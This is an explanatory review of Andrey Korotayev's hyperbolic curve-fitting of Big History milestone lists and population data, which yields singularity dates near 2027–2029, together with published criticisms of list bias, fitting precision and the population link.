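# Andrey Korotayev's dating of a 21st-century singularity: criticisms and replies

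## How Korotayev arrived at 2027 and 2029

Andrey Korotayev is a Russian scholar at HSE University and the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow. He works in cliodynamics, the study of history with mathematical models and quantitative data, and in Big History, which treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history. In 2018 he analyzed two lists of turning points, one running from the Milky Way to the internet and the other from the origin of life to the late twentieth century. He found that the speed at which the turning points follow one another is best described in both lists by a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

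The American inventor Ray Kurzweil famously expects "the Singularity", an unprecedented burst of technological change, around 2045. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, instead reads his own similar dates as a sign that the long acceleration of history is ending. In his calculation, "singularity" is a mathematical term for the year, written t*, in which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite.

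### Three kinds of growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year. Its rate of increase is proportional to its size (dy/dt = ky), so it doubles at regular intervals, roughly every 35 years at 2% a year. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size (dy/dt = y²/C), and the solution of that equation is

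y = C / (t* − t)

where t is the year and C and t* are constants. To double y, one has to halve the time left until t*. A century before t* the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then 12.5, and so on. There are infinitely many of these waiting times, yet together they add up to exactly 100 years. In the year t* the denominator is zero and y has no finite value.

Logistic growth begins much like exponential growth but slows as it nears a ceiling, K (dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K)). The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where y reaches half of K, and after that each year adds less than the year before. Logistic and exponential curves both stay finite at every date, so of the three only the hyperbola has a singularity date. Fitting a hyperbola to an accelerating series produces such a date whether or not anything will happen in that year.

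### From a list of events to a rate

Korotayev based his calculations on two lists of milestones, events that each list's author counts as major jumps in complexity. Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva, compiled the first list, and Kurzweil charted its 27 milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second list, of about 20 "biospheric revolutions", from different sources and without knowing of the first.

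Kurzweil's chart plots the time to the next event against the date of each milestone, and the points fall towards the present. In 2003, Panov divided 1 by the number of years to the next event to get the number of events per year. Two milestones 1,000 years apart yield a rate of 0.001 a year, and two milestones 50 years apart a rate of 0.02. Korotayev uses this step, which he calls Panov's transformation, and calls the result the macrodevelopment rate. The rate contains no more information than the interval, but its curve rises towards the present, so its shape can be compared with the standard growth curves.

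Where Panov gives a range of dates, Korotayev uses the midpoint, so a burst of new ape species "25–20 million years ago" is dated to 22.5 million. The last event on a list has no rate, because no later event follows it. Panov's last event, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, only marks the end of the interval that began with the information revolution of 1950.

### Fitting the curve

The next step measures time backwards from t*, a date that the calculation has yet to find. If x is the number of years remaining, so that x = t* − t, the formula to fit is a power law:

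y = C / x^β

The power law has three unknowns, C, β and t*, and is a simple hyperbola when the exponent β equals 1. For any trial value of t*, one can work out x for every milestone and plot the rates against it with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law is a straight line on such a chart, so the best t* is the one whose points lie closest to a line. The usual criterion is least squares, which selects the t* that gives the smallest total of squared distances between the points and the line. Moving t* by ten years shifts the transistor considerably on the chart but does not visibly move the first mammals, so the fitted date depends almost entirely on the most recent milestones.

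For the Modis–Kurzweil list Korotayev obtains

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989

and for the Panov list

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991.

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so both fits leave about 0.1 per cent unexplained. The exponents are so close to 1 that he drops them and uses the hyperbolas 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t).

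One point shows how the formula works. Modis counts back from the year 2000 and puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before it, in 1775, and modern physics 100 years before it, in 1900. The two are 125 years apart, which makes a rate of 1/125, or 0.008 a year. In 1775 there were 254 years to go until 2029, and 2.054/254 is 0.0081. The agreement is almost perfect. Other milestones from the same list, put through the same arithmetic, do less well:

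| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Rate from the list | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.00000000050 | 0.00000000051 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.00016 | 0.00019 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 0.0032 | 0.0036 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.0080 | 0.0081 |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
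| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The formula gives a rate that is a fifth too low for modern physics and about a sixth too high for the next milestone. Errors of that size barely reduce R² because the rates span eight orders of magnitude.

The constant in the numerator, C, is close to 2, so the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left until t*. At the Industrial Revolution, for example, 254 years remained, and the next milestone came 125 years later. Korotayev describes the same pattern across larger and smaller scales, with milestones arriving at about one per billion years two billion years before the singularity date, one per millennium two thousand years before it, and one per century two hundred years before it. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of ten, the rate rises by a factor of ten. Taken literally, the rule implies an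 endless series of milestones in the last few years before 2029.

By his own account, Korotayev had "serious doubts" about both lists. He objected to the choice of milestones, their descriptions and their dates, and began to take the lists seriously only when the two independent compilations produced nearly the same equation. The match between the exponents impressed him more than the match between the dates. The dates depend on the method used. Panov, who had analysed his own list with a different technique, placed its singularity in 2004.

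### The correction of Kurzweil

Korotayev finds it hard to understand why Kurzweil, who had the first list, the chart and the word "singularity", still called the pattern exponential. On pages 22 and 23 of his book, Kurzweil correctly explains what a mathematical singularity is, using the example of a constant divided by a number that shrinks towards zero, and prints a drawing of the resulting hyperbola. His own chart of milestones, "Countdown to Singularity", appears a few pages earlier and has the same shape rotated by 180 degrees, but he never connects the two.

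Korotayev fits both an exponential and a hyperbola to the transformed list. When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, an exponential appears as a straight line, and the milestones bend sharply away from it. When both axes are logarithmic, a hyperbola appears as a straight line, and the milestones lie along it. An exponential has no singularity date, and according to Korotayev, Kurzweil never formally extrapolated the curve. The hyperbola does have a mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil had failed to notice, and it falls in 2029, only 16 years before the 2045 date in his book. The exponential curve he said he was describing does not support 2045.

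### The population equation and 13 November 2026

The third series is much older than the other two. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a short paper on world population in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the number of people alive between the year 1 and 1958, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts. The result was again a power law with an exponent close to 1:

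N = C / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the world's population. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 fell on a Friday. It was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and points out that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

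Korotayev rounds the equation to N = 215,000/(2027 − t), with N in millions, and reports an R² of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970. For 1960 it gives 3.2 billion people, when the actual population was roughly 3 billion. It has the same form as the two milestone equations, but describes a number of people, N, rather than a speed, y. The three singularity dates lie within about two years of one another. Korotayev warns in a footnote that he "would not take too seriously such astonishingly similar values" of t*, since much of the agreement must be coincidence.

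The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since reanalyzed the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. The date is roughly unchanged, but the period of hyperbolic growth shrinks to about three centuries, from the two millennia von Foerster had found.

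Life.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему «конец света» 13 ноября 2026 года не наступил* (2026), a Russian news report published two days after the date, says that the "end of the world" predicted for Friday, 13 November 2026 did not happen. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower 8.2 billion for the same month. By contrast, Korotayev's rounded equation gives 430 billion for 1 July.

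In 2018 Korotayev asked what reason there was to think that population growth would speed up by several orders of magnitude before that Friday, and answered, "There are no grounds to expect this at all." By his reckoning, the population had begun to leave the hyperbola in the early 1970s. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says the equation tracked population closely until the late 1970s, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The dates differ partly because of what is being measured. The link between population size and percentage growth, which defines hyperbolic growth, was already weakening in the mid-1960s according to TechSpot, while the total stayed near the curve for some time afterwards.

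Von Foerster may not have expected anything to happen on 13 November either. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion section looks ahead to a "people-stat", a set of social, biological or ecological limits that would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. Korotayev similarly holds that the equation implied a pattern many centuries old was about to give way to a different one. The quiet passing of the date therefore refutes a literal extrapolation of the curve, which Korotayev had rejected in advance, but does little to test his own reading.

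### The 2024 restatement

Six years later, in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) repeated 2029 and 2027 with the same equations and R² values, and then applied the method to the early universe. There the milestones are the phases that followed the Big Bang, and the rate falls with time instead of rising. The best fit is y = 0.549/x^0.998 (R² = 0.999996), where x is now the number of years since the Big Bang.

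The paper then questions its own result, remarking that "the correlation seems too good". Each cosmic phase comes, on average, some 40 million times as long after the Big Bang as the one before, so the gap between an event and its predecessor is almost equal to the event's time since the Big Bang. Because the rate is defined as one divided by the gap, it is almost one divided by the time since the Big Bang, and a formula of the type C/x comes out whatever the data are. The paper accepts that this is a poor test for a singularity. It does not extend the remark to the two lists from Earth's history, although they rest on the same definition of the rate. Their milestones are much closer together, with the time remaining until the singularity shrinking by a factor of only two or three from one to the next, so the effect should be weaker there, though it would be surprising if it were absent.

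## Whether the lists of events are biased

### What Modis said about his own data

Modis himself sharply criticized the Modis–Kurzweil list. In *The Singularity Myth*, his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) objected to how Kurzweil had used the data. All the data for the graphs in the book's opening chapter came from two articles that Modis had published in 2002 and 2003, for which he had gathered fourteen sets of milestones. He had wanted the sets to be independent but, by his own account, "did not succeed very well". The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had given him one set without dates, and Modis supplied the dates. Another set consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve sets, which he already had, heavily influenced both of these sets. Some of the material was also weak, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

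Only one of the fourteen sets, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the internet. Most of the others came from specialists who covered a limited stretch of time and gave the most weight to their own discipline. Modis had disclosed the two dependent sets in his articles. He faults Kurzweil for not checking the data or estimating their uncertainty, and for counting a fifteenth "independent" source. That source, the list in the 2003 article, was the average of thirteen of the sets Kurzweil had already counted.

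The criticism was aimed at Kurzweil, twelve years before Korotayev's paper, but it also applies to Korotayev because he fits the same averaged list. The average leaves out only one of the fourteen sets, so it includes at least one of the two dependent ones. Korotayev chose this list because Modis gives every date. Another of Kurzweil's charts looked a bit more convincing to him, but he could not trace the data behind it. Averaging probably also explains some odd dates. For example, Modis combines the asteroid collision that ended the dinosaurs and the first primates in one milestone, dated to 54.6 million years ago, about 11 million years after the collision.

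Korotayev found further slips. Modis counts back from the year 2000, but his dates for writing, Greek democracy and the Renaissance seem to be counted from a few years earlier. The popular version of the list also has a misprint that places the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago instead of 11,000. Korotayev is not surprised that most historians share his doubts about both lists. An error of a few years hardly matters on a scale of billions of years, but a bias in the choice of events could matter a great deal.

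### Two lists and one equation

Korotayev answers these doubts by pointing to a second list rather than by defending individual milestones. Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently, and Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Korotayev compared their bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis had relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works, nine were Western works in Russian translation and three were in English. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's list because the later English version added four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted.

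The two men also chose largely different events. Only the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Each has a milestone in 1950, but for Modis it stands for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and for Panov it is the beginning of the post-industrial economy. Elsewhere they are far apart:

| Event | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov list |
|---|---|---|
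| Cambrian explosion | 430 million years ago | 550 million years ago |
| First flowering plants | 139 million years ago | Not listed |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| Standardized stone tools | Not listed | 400,000 years ago |
| Use of fire | 325,000 years ago | 650,000 years ago |

Yet the two fitted equations have nearly the same exponent, constant and date. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real regularity in how complexity has grown on Earth. Seven years later, he repeated both the doubts and the reply in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025).

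The argument rules out the possibility that one compiler copied the other or that both copied the same textbook, but it is much weaker against a bias that any two educated people would have shared around 2000. Both compilers knew the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and using different sources would not correct for that. Panov's references also include a 1996 work by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, which Korotayev cites elsewhere in his paper for the hyperbolic growth of population, so Panov probably had a hyperbolic curve in mind when he drew up his list.

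The mismatches between the lists can also support the view that the lists are biased. The fit depends only on the events' dates, not on what the events were. If the turning points were objective features of history, two careful compilers would probably find mostly the same ones. If they choose different events but get the same spacing, the spacing may come from how people choose events. Korotayev could answer that if history really accelerates, each later period has more candidate events, so any reasonable sample would show the acceleration, and the lists alone cannot show which explanation is right.

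The lists do, however, become more detailed towards the present. Modis's milestone at 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion, the vertebrates, and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years. He gives the steam engine and the automobile separate milestones, 125 years apart.

### How a steady history can look hyperbolic

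This sort of distortion is called the Weber–Fechner effect, the tendency to perceive differences in proportion to the size of the things compared. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 can just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,100. Similarly, ten years can separate two eras of the twentieth century, but nobody would divide the Stone Age so finely.

A short calculation, this reference's own, shows what such a habit does to a list of milestones. Suppose a chronicler chooses events whose ages, counted back from the time of writing, shrink by a constant factor α from each event to the next. With α = 2, the events might lie 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years back. The event after one of age a has age a/α, so the wait between them is

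a − a/α = a(α − 1)/α

The macrodevelopment rate is one divided by the wait:

rate = [α/(α − 1)] / a

This is the hyperbola C/(t* − t) with an exponent of exactly 1, where C is α/(α − 1) and t* is the year in which the chronicler is writing. A chronicler who picked events at these distances would get a perfect fit even if history had not sped up, for example if notable events had occurred once a decade for thousands of years.

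For α = 2 the rate is 2/a. Korotayev's fitted constants are 2.054 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.886 for Panov's, which correspond to ages that shrink by factors of 1.95 and 2.13. Panov's own estimate of the factor was higher, at 2.67, according to Korotayev's slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), and this would make the constant 1.6. Much of the difference between 1.886 and 1.6 disappears if one keeps the exponent of 1.01 that Korotayev rounds to 1, because 1.886/x^1.01 is about 1.6/x ten million years before the singularity date.

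On this account, the similarity between the two constants is not very remarkable, because C depends largely on how many milestones a compiler picks, and Modis and Panov picked similar numbers, 27 and about 20. A list of 100 milestones over the span of the Modis–Kurzweil list, with gaps proportional to their age, would give a constant of about 5.

If the hyperbola came only from a chronicler's bias toward recent events, it should become infinite at the time of writing. The singularity dates of 2029 and 2027 fall about 25 years after Modis and Panov compiled their lists, which counts against this simplest version of the objection. However, the technique Panov used gave 2004, and he had first presented his results in November 2003.

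The later dates may also be partly due to caution about recent events. If the time remaining until 2000 halved with each milestone, the one in 1950 would be followed by another in 1975. Neither list has a milestone between 1950 and the 1990s, and a long final gap makes the fitted date later.

Caution about calling recent events historic would be sensible. In *Predicting History*, Connelly, Watts and colleagues used machine learning on large digitized archives to test whether people can recognize a historic event while it is happening. They conclude that claims to have done so are likely to be spurious, and that many events later considered historic attract little attention at the time. This bears on Modis's list because its last milestone, the internet and the human genome, was five years old by his own reckoning.

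### Schmidhuber's warning

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the problem of memory in 2006, after drawing up a list of his own. Schmidhuber (2006), *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, counts back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, and the interval then halves at every step. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, or about 8200 BCE, writing at 64 and the democracy of ancient Greece at 32. He allows an error of not much more than 10 per cent on each date. Because of the halving, the list follows 2/(2040 − t) by construction, with practically the same constant that Korotayev later found in the other two lists.

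Schmidhuber then advises readers to treat the list skeptically, because he may have picked out the patterns he wanted. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence, and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. The entry for about 2000 includes a mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence, his own field, and he asks whether anyone will consider it a milestone in the future. In a later paper, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he remarks that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

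He suspects Kurzweil of a similar bias, since the historians Kurzweil relies on are all contemporary. To show how the past might look from another date, he imagines a historian in 1525. For this historian, the great recent events are Western printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the dates converge around 1540.

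Panov's transformation turns the two intervals into rates of 1/48 and 1/24 a year, which exactly equal 2/(1540 − t) for 1444 and 1492. Korotayev's equation gives a wait of 285 years between an event in 1444 and the next one. Modis, looking back from 2000, puts the printing press and the discovery of the New World into a single milestone. The historian of 1525 is invented and three suitable dates are easy to find, so the example shows how bias could arise but is not evidence of what people thought at the time.

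Schmidhuber suggested that the pattern might come from a rule of memory, by which people and the history books of whole societies give equal space to intervals that double in length the further back they lie. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get as much space as the period from two to four. If each interval contributes one event, each event is half as old as the one before it, which is the case α = 2. He posed this as a question and repeated it in an update, still without answering it (Schmidhuber 2012).

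### Separating perspective from acceleration

Korotayev (2020) addressed the objection in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, a chapter of a book he edited with the American researcher David LePoire. In the abstract, he grants that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a series with a hyperbolic shape, but maintains that the pattern in the two lists is due "first of all" to a real hyperbolic acceleration. The phrase "first of all" implies that perception may also have contributed, but he does not say there how much. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book, Harper (2020) says that the chapter "clearly shows" the pattern to be real, but does not explain how it does so.

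Other contributors were less convinced. Korotayev and LePoire write in *The Singularity in Big History* that these contributors' readings of the trend range from an approaching technological singularity to "no pattern at all". Harper also reports that the economist Graeme Snooks finds an exponential trend instead of a hyperbola in his own empirical analysis. If so, the shape of the curve depends on what researchers choose to measure.

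Biased perception does not explain all of the acceleration. In Panov's account, life consisted of cells without nuclei for its first 2 to 2.5 billion years, and selective memory cannot explain the absence of animals from that period. World population, which can be estimated without choosing events, also grew faster and faster until the twentieth century. The exact hyperbola is doubtful, because a real but irregular acceleration would also produce an exponent close to 1 if chroniclers spaced their milestones in proportion to how long ago they occurred.

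Researchers could test for bias by defining a milestone before looking at any dates, for example as a new level of biological organization or a set increase in energy use per person. People who did not know the hypothesis would then apply the definition with equal care to every period. If the dates still fit a hyperbola, Korotayev's case would be much stronger. The test would be difficult because a single definition would have to cover both bacteria and steam engines, and Modis's experience with his specialists suggests that specialists would favour their own fields.

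Lists compiled in earlier centuries would provide a more direct test. If the apparent acceleration comes from the compiler's perspective, a curve fitted to a list from 1500 should become infinite soon after 1500, and one fitted to a list from 1800 soon after 1800. If the acceleration is real and hyperbolic, both curves should become infinite near 2027. Cutting off the existing lists at 1500 would not provide this test, because Modis and Panov would still have chosen the remaining events from the perspective of about 2000.

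Korotayev mentions an early calculation of this kind, by the American historian Henry Adams, in a footnote. In 1909 Adams calculated a singularity date from human history, getting 1921 in one version of the calculation and 2025 in another.

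## How precise the dates are and whether population growth confirms them

Even with a perfect list of milestones, the year given by the fit would be far less certain than an R² of 0.999 suggests. In 2006, Modis objected to the use of this statistic as a sign of quality on Kurzweil's exponential charts. He drew a steep trend and a nearly horizontal one and pointed out that they can still be 100 per cent correlated. A high value shows that two series rise together, but they may still be far apart. Modis preferred to add up the squared distances between the data and the curve.

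Korotayev finds his dates by least squares, so he avoids the problem in Modis's drawing. But his R² is high mainly because the rates span eight orders of magnitude, and for the same reason, changing the date barely changes R².

Modis's dates fit a hyperbola well, whatever the reason, but the fit does not fix the singularity date to within several decades. Moving that date from 2029 to 2058 changes the time between an event and the singularity by 0.003 per cent for an event a million years ago, and by 37 per cent, from 79 years to 108, for one in 1950. In practice, only the last few milestones help distinguish the two dates, and they barely affect R². Repeating the regression on Modis's dates with the singularity date, t*, set at 2029 gives an R² of 0.9989, the figure Korotayev reports. R² is 0.9988 with t* at 2010 or 2058, and still 0.9984 with t* at 2100. The exponent also changes little,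 from 0.998 for 2010 to 1.011 for 2058.

Drawing on experience with liquids near a critical point, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) warn in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that data far from a singularity inevitably give large errors in the fitted constants, even when the curve seems to follow the data accurately. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes that a chart with two logarithmic axes is good for finding the exponent but poor for finding the date. He plots 1 divided by the population against time on a linear axis, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date, t*.

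### A refit that gives 2058 and 2016

The physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) refitted both milestone lists in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution* and got different dates. Their model assumes that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Each new element multiplies the number of possible combinations, though larger combinations succeed less often. The rate of new milestones is then proportional to e^(βM), where M is the number of milestones so far, and solving that equation gives a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. The *European Economic Review* published the work in 2025 as *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*.

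In their version, the wait for the next milestone is β times the time left until t*, so β is the inverse of Korotayev's constant C. They estimated β from each list as a whole but forced the line through the last wait. On the Modis–Kurzweil list that wait is 45 years, and they start it in 1970. With β = 0.513 this gives

t* = 1970 + 45/0.513 ≈ 2058

with a margin of 18 years either way. For Panov's list the same calculation is 1950 + 40/0.608, or about 2016 ± 3, a date already in the past when they published it.

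The choice of a single milestone's date can change the formula's result considerably. If Modis had placed his final milestone ten years earlier, the last wait would have been 35 years and the singularity date about 20 years sooner. Bellina and colleagues themselves write of the "ambiguity and arbitrariness" of such estimates and note that the result depends strongly on where the data end.

The starting year of 1970 seems to be a slip. Bellina and colleagues count Modis's figures back from 2020, but Modis took 2000 as the present. Their count puts the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970 and the internet in 2015. They converted Panov's dates correctly. Moving all of Modis's dates back by 20 years leaves β unchanged and changes the singularity date from 2058 to about 2038. With the same margin, the range becomes 2020 to 2056, which includes Korotayev's 2029. The range for Panov's list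 still excludes 2027. After the correction, the two lists give singularity dates 22 years apart, compared with two years under Korotayev's method, so the close match depends on the fitting method.

Bellina and colleagues also argue that real systems develop in separate steps and that a step-by-step version of the model has no singularity. In their worked example, each milestone raises the rate by a factor of 1.513, so a wait of 45 years is followed by waits of 30 and 20 years. This puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, or in 2025 and 2045 on Modis's count. The calculation runs past 2058 without anything becoming infinite.

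Their point holds for a model that advances by a fixed step, such as a year, because a finite number of steps can add only a finite amount. The worked example, however, advances from one milestone to the next. Each wait is a third shorter than the one before, and the waits total about 133 years. Infinitely many milestones would still have to occur before 2103, or before 2083 with the corrected dates. The steps in this example delay the singularity by one 45-year wait but do not remove it.

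Bellina and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the model's singularity date is practically unrelated to a slowdown because the model contains no shortage of resources or any other brake. Korotayev can answer that nothing real becomes infinite, so growth must leave the curve before t*. That is true of the continuous curve, but it only sets a latest possible date, itself uncertain by decades. It does not explain why the slowdown should begin shortly before t* rather than a century earlier.

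### Dates from other methods and other data

Other methods and data series widen the spread of dates. According to Korotayev, Sergey Grinchenko made the earliest known calculation of this kind for the evolution of the planet in 2001 and got a date of 1981. Panov's technique gave 2004. Korotayev and his co-authors had previously calculated 2005 from estimates of world GDP, the same year Rein Taagepera had obtained in 1976 from the figures then available.

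Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, arrived at 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. They had added oscillations to the power law because a plain power law did not determine the date. Many solutions fitted almost equally well, and 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration of population. An unconstrained fit gave 2078. Yakovenko points out that the exponent in their results changes with the date, from 0.88 for 2030 to 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. He considers these differences too small to rule out a simple hyperbola, and with data from after 2000 he gets an exponent of 1 and a date of 2030.

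Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) allows for chance events such as plagues and wars by including random shocks in a model of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. He fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Projected forward from 2019, output becomes infinite around 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He also ran the fitted model thousands of times from its starting point in 10,000 BCE, and the median date at which output became infinite was 1527. In a smaller set of 20 runs, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others. Even if history did follow a law of this kind, the date would depend heavily on chance.

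| Analysis | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | His own series of evolutionary stages | 1981 |
| Panov | Panov list | 2004 |
| Korotayev and co-authors | World GDP | 2005 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov list | 2016 ± 3 |
| Korotayev | Panov list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 |
| Yakovenko | World population since 1700 | 2030 |
| Roodman | Gross world product | 2047 ± 16 |
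| Bellina and colleagues | World GDP | 2048 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economy | 2052 ± 10 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis–Kurzweil list | 2058 ± 18 (about 2038 if corrected) |
| Bellina and colleagues | World population since 1000 | 2084 |

The last row shows how much the projected date depends on where the series ends. By 2020 population growth had been slowing for decades, and a line forced through the 2020 figure reaches infinity much later than von Foerster's. Von Foerster had already recognized this effect in his own paper, as Bellina and colleagues recall. With data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have projected one only about 30 years ahead. Given this spread, Korotayev was right to suspect that the close match between his dates and von Foerster's is in large part a coincidence.

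### More people, more inventors

Korotayev's case for a connection with population does not need the dates to match to the year. He argues that population and technology accelerated together because each drove the other, a mechanism the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Better technology feeds more people. If technology's percentage growth is proportional to the population N, and N rises in step with technology, then the population's percentage growth is also proportional to N. That gives dN/dt = kN², whose solution is a hyperbola.

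A rising percentage growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity; whether one occurs depends on the strength of the feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines growth of the form dA/dt = f(A). If f(A) is kA^(1+ε), A reaches infinity at a finite date for any ε above zero. But there is a narrow zone between this and exponential growth where, for example, the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A. In that case, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

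To connect population with the milestones themselves, Korotayev uses a calculation by Alexey Fomin. During the human part of Panov's list, population grew about 2.8-fold from each revolution to the next. Over the same stretch, the intervals between revolutions shrank by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8. If n is the number of revolutions so far and α is the common factor, then N = kα^n. Combining this with N = C/(2027 − t) and solving for n gives

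n = A − ln(2027 − t)/ln α

where A is a constant. The rate of revolutions is the derivative:

dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(2027 − t)

The number of people and the rate of revolutions thus follow the same curve, and Korotayev concludes that the resemblance between the two equations is "by no means a coincidence". The constant 1/ln α is 1.02 with Panov's α of 2.67, but the fit to Panov's list gave 1.886. Most of the gap arises because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its interval. He notes that using the midpoint brings the fitted constant closer to 1.

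The link between population growth and Panov's milestones is weaker independent evidence than it looks, because any two hyperbolas with the same t* match automatically. From 1500 to 1835, the midpoints of two neighbouring revolutions on Panov's list, the time left until 2027 falls from 527 years to 192. Korotayev's population equation gives 408 million people for 1500 and 1.12 billion for 1835. Both quantities change by a factor of 2.7 because the equation sets population equal to a constant divided by the time left. If a compiler spaced milestones more closely toward the present because of perspective, as in the Weber–Fechner effect, the same match would appear without any causal link. Kremer's mechanism could explain the match, but the match does not show that the mechanism was at work.

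### A level and a rate

Bellina and colleagues reject the comparison. They say some works, including the book Korotayev edited with LePoire, mistakenly treat the two hyperbolas as products of one process. The population curve describes a level, while the milestone curve describes a rate. When the time left before the singularity falls from 1,000 years to 100, the population equation gives ten times as many people, but the fit to Panov's list adds only about four milestones to the total. In their model, population grows through the interaction of pairs, which gives an equation in N², while milestones arise from combinations of any size.

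They also apply the theory to US patents between 1800 and 2020. Patents combine technologies, which the patent office records as codes, and the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes has grown roughly linearly, so the number of patents has grown exponentially, with no singularity. This fits poorly with the idea that invention in general speeds up hyperbolically. However, patents are an imperfect test because they include minor improvements as well as major ones, while milestones are by definition rare.

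The charge of confusing a level with a rate is not entirely fair to Korotayev, who explained the difference in an appendix to his 2018 paper. He points out that if population follows C/(t* − t), the number of people added each year follows C/(t* − t)², while the total number of milestones grows only logarithmically. He then uses Fomin's calculation to explain why a level and a rate should nevertheless follow the same curve. If the number of inventors sets the pace of invention, a level determines a rate, as Kremer's argument also requires.

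Korotayev limits his conclusion about population growth to the social phase of history, so population cannot confirm the milestones from the first cells to the apes, which cover nearly all of the 4 billion years. Whether it confirms the human milestones is also in doubt. Korotayev cites Kremer for a hyperbolic pattern going back one million years and Kapitza for one going back four million. Yakovenko, however, finds that the population curve from 10,000 BCE to 1700 points to a singularity in 3130. The yearly increase roughly quadrupled around 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and only then did the curve begin to point to 2030.

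Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues similarly find that the 2026 curve describes population well for about 290 years of the industrial era. Before that, they find long periods of exponential growth and, around the time of the Roman Empire, more than 500 years when the population stayed near 200 million. If they and Yakovenko are right, only the last three events on Panov's list fall within the period when population followed a curve with a singularity near 2027.

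### Is economic history hyperbolic at all?

Researchers interested in future economic growth have debated a similar question. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that growth was hyperbolic from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, meaning that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. He found very little empirical support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

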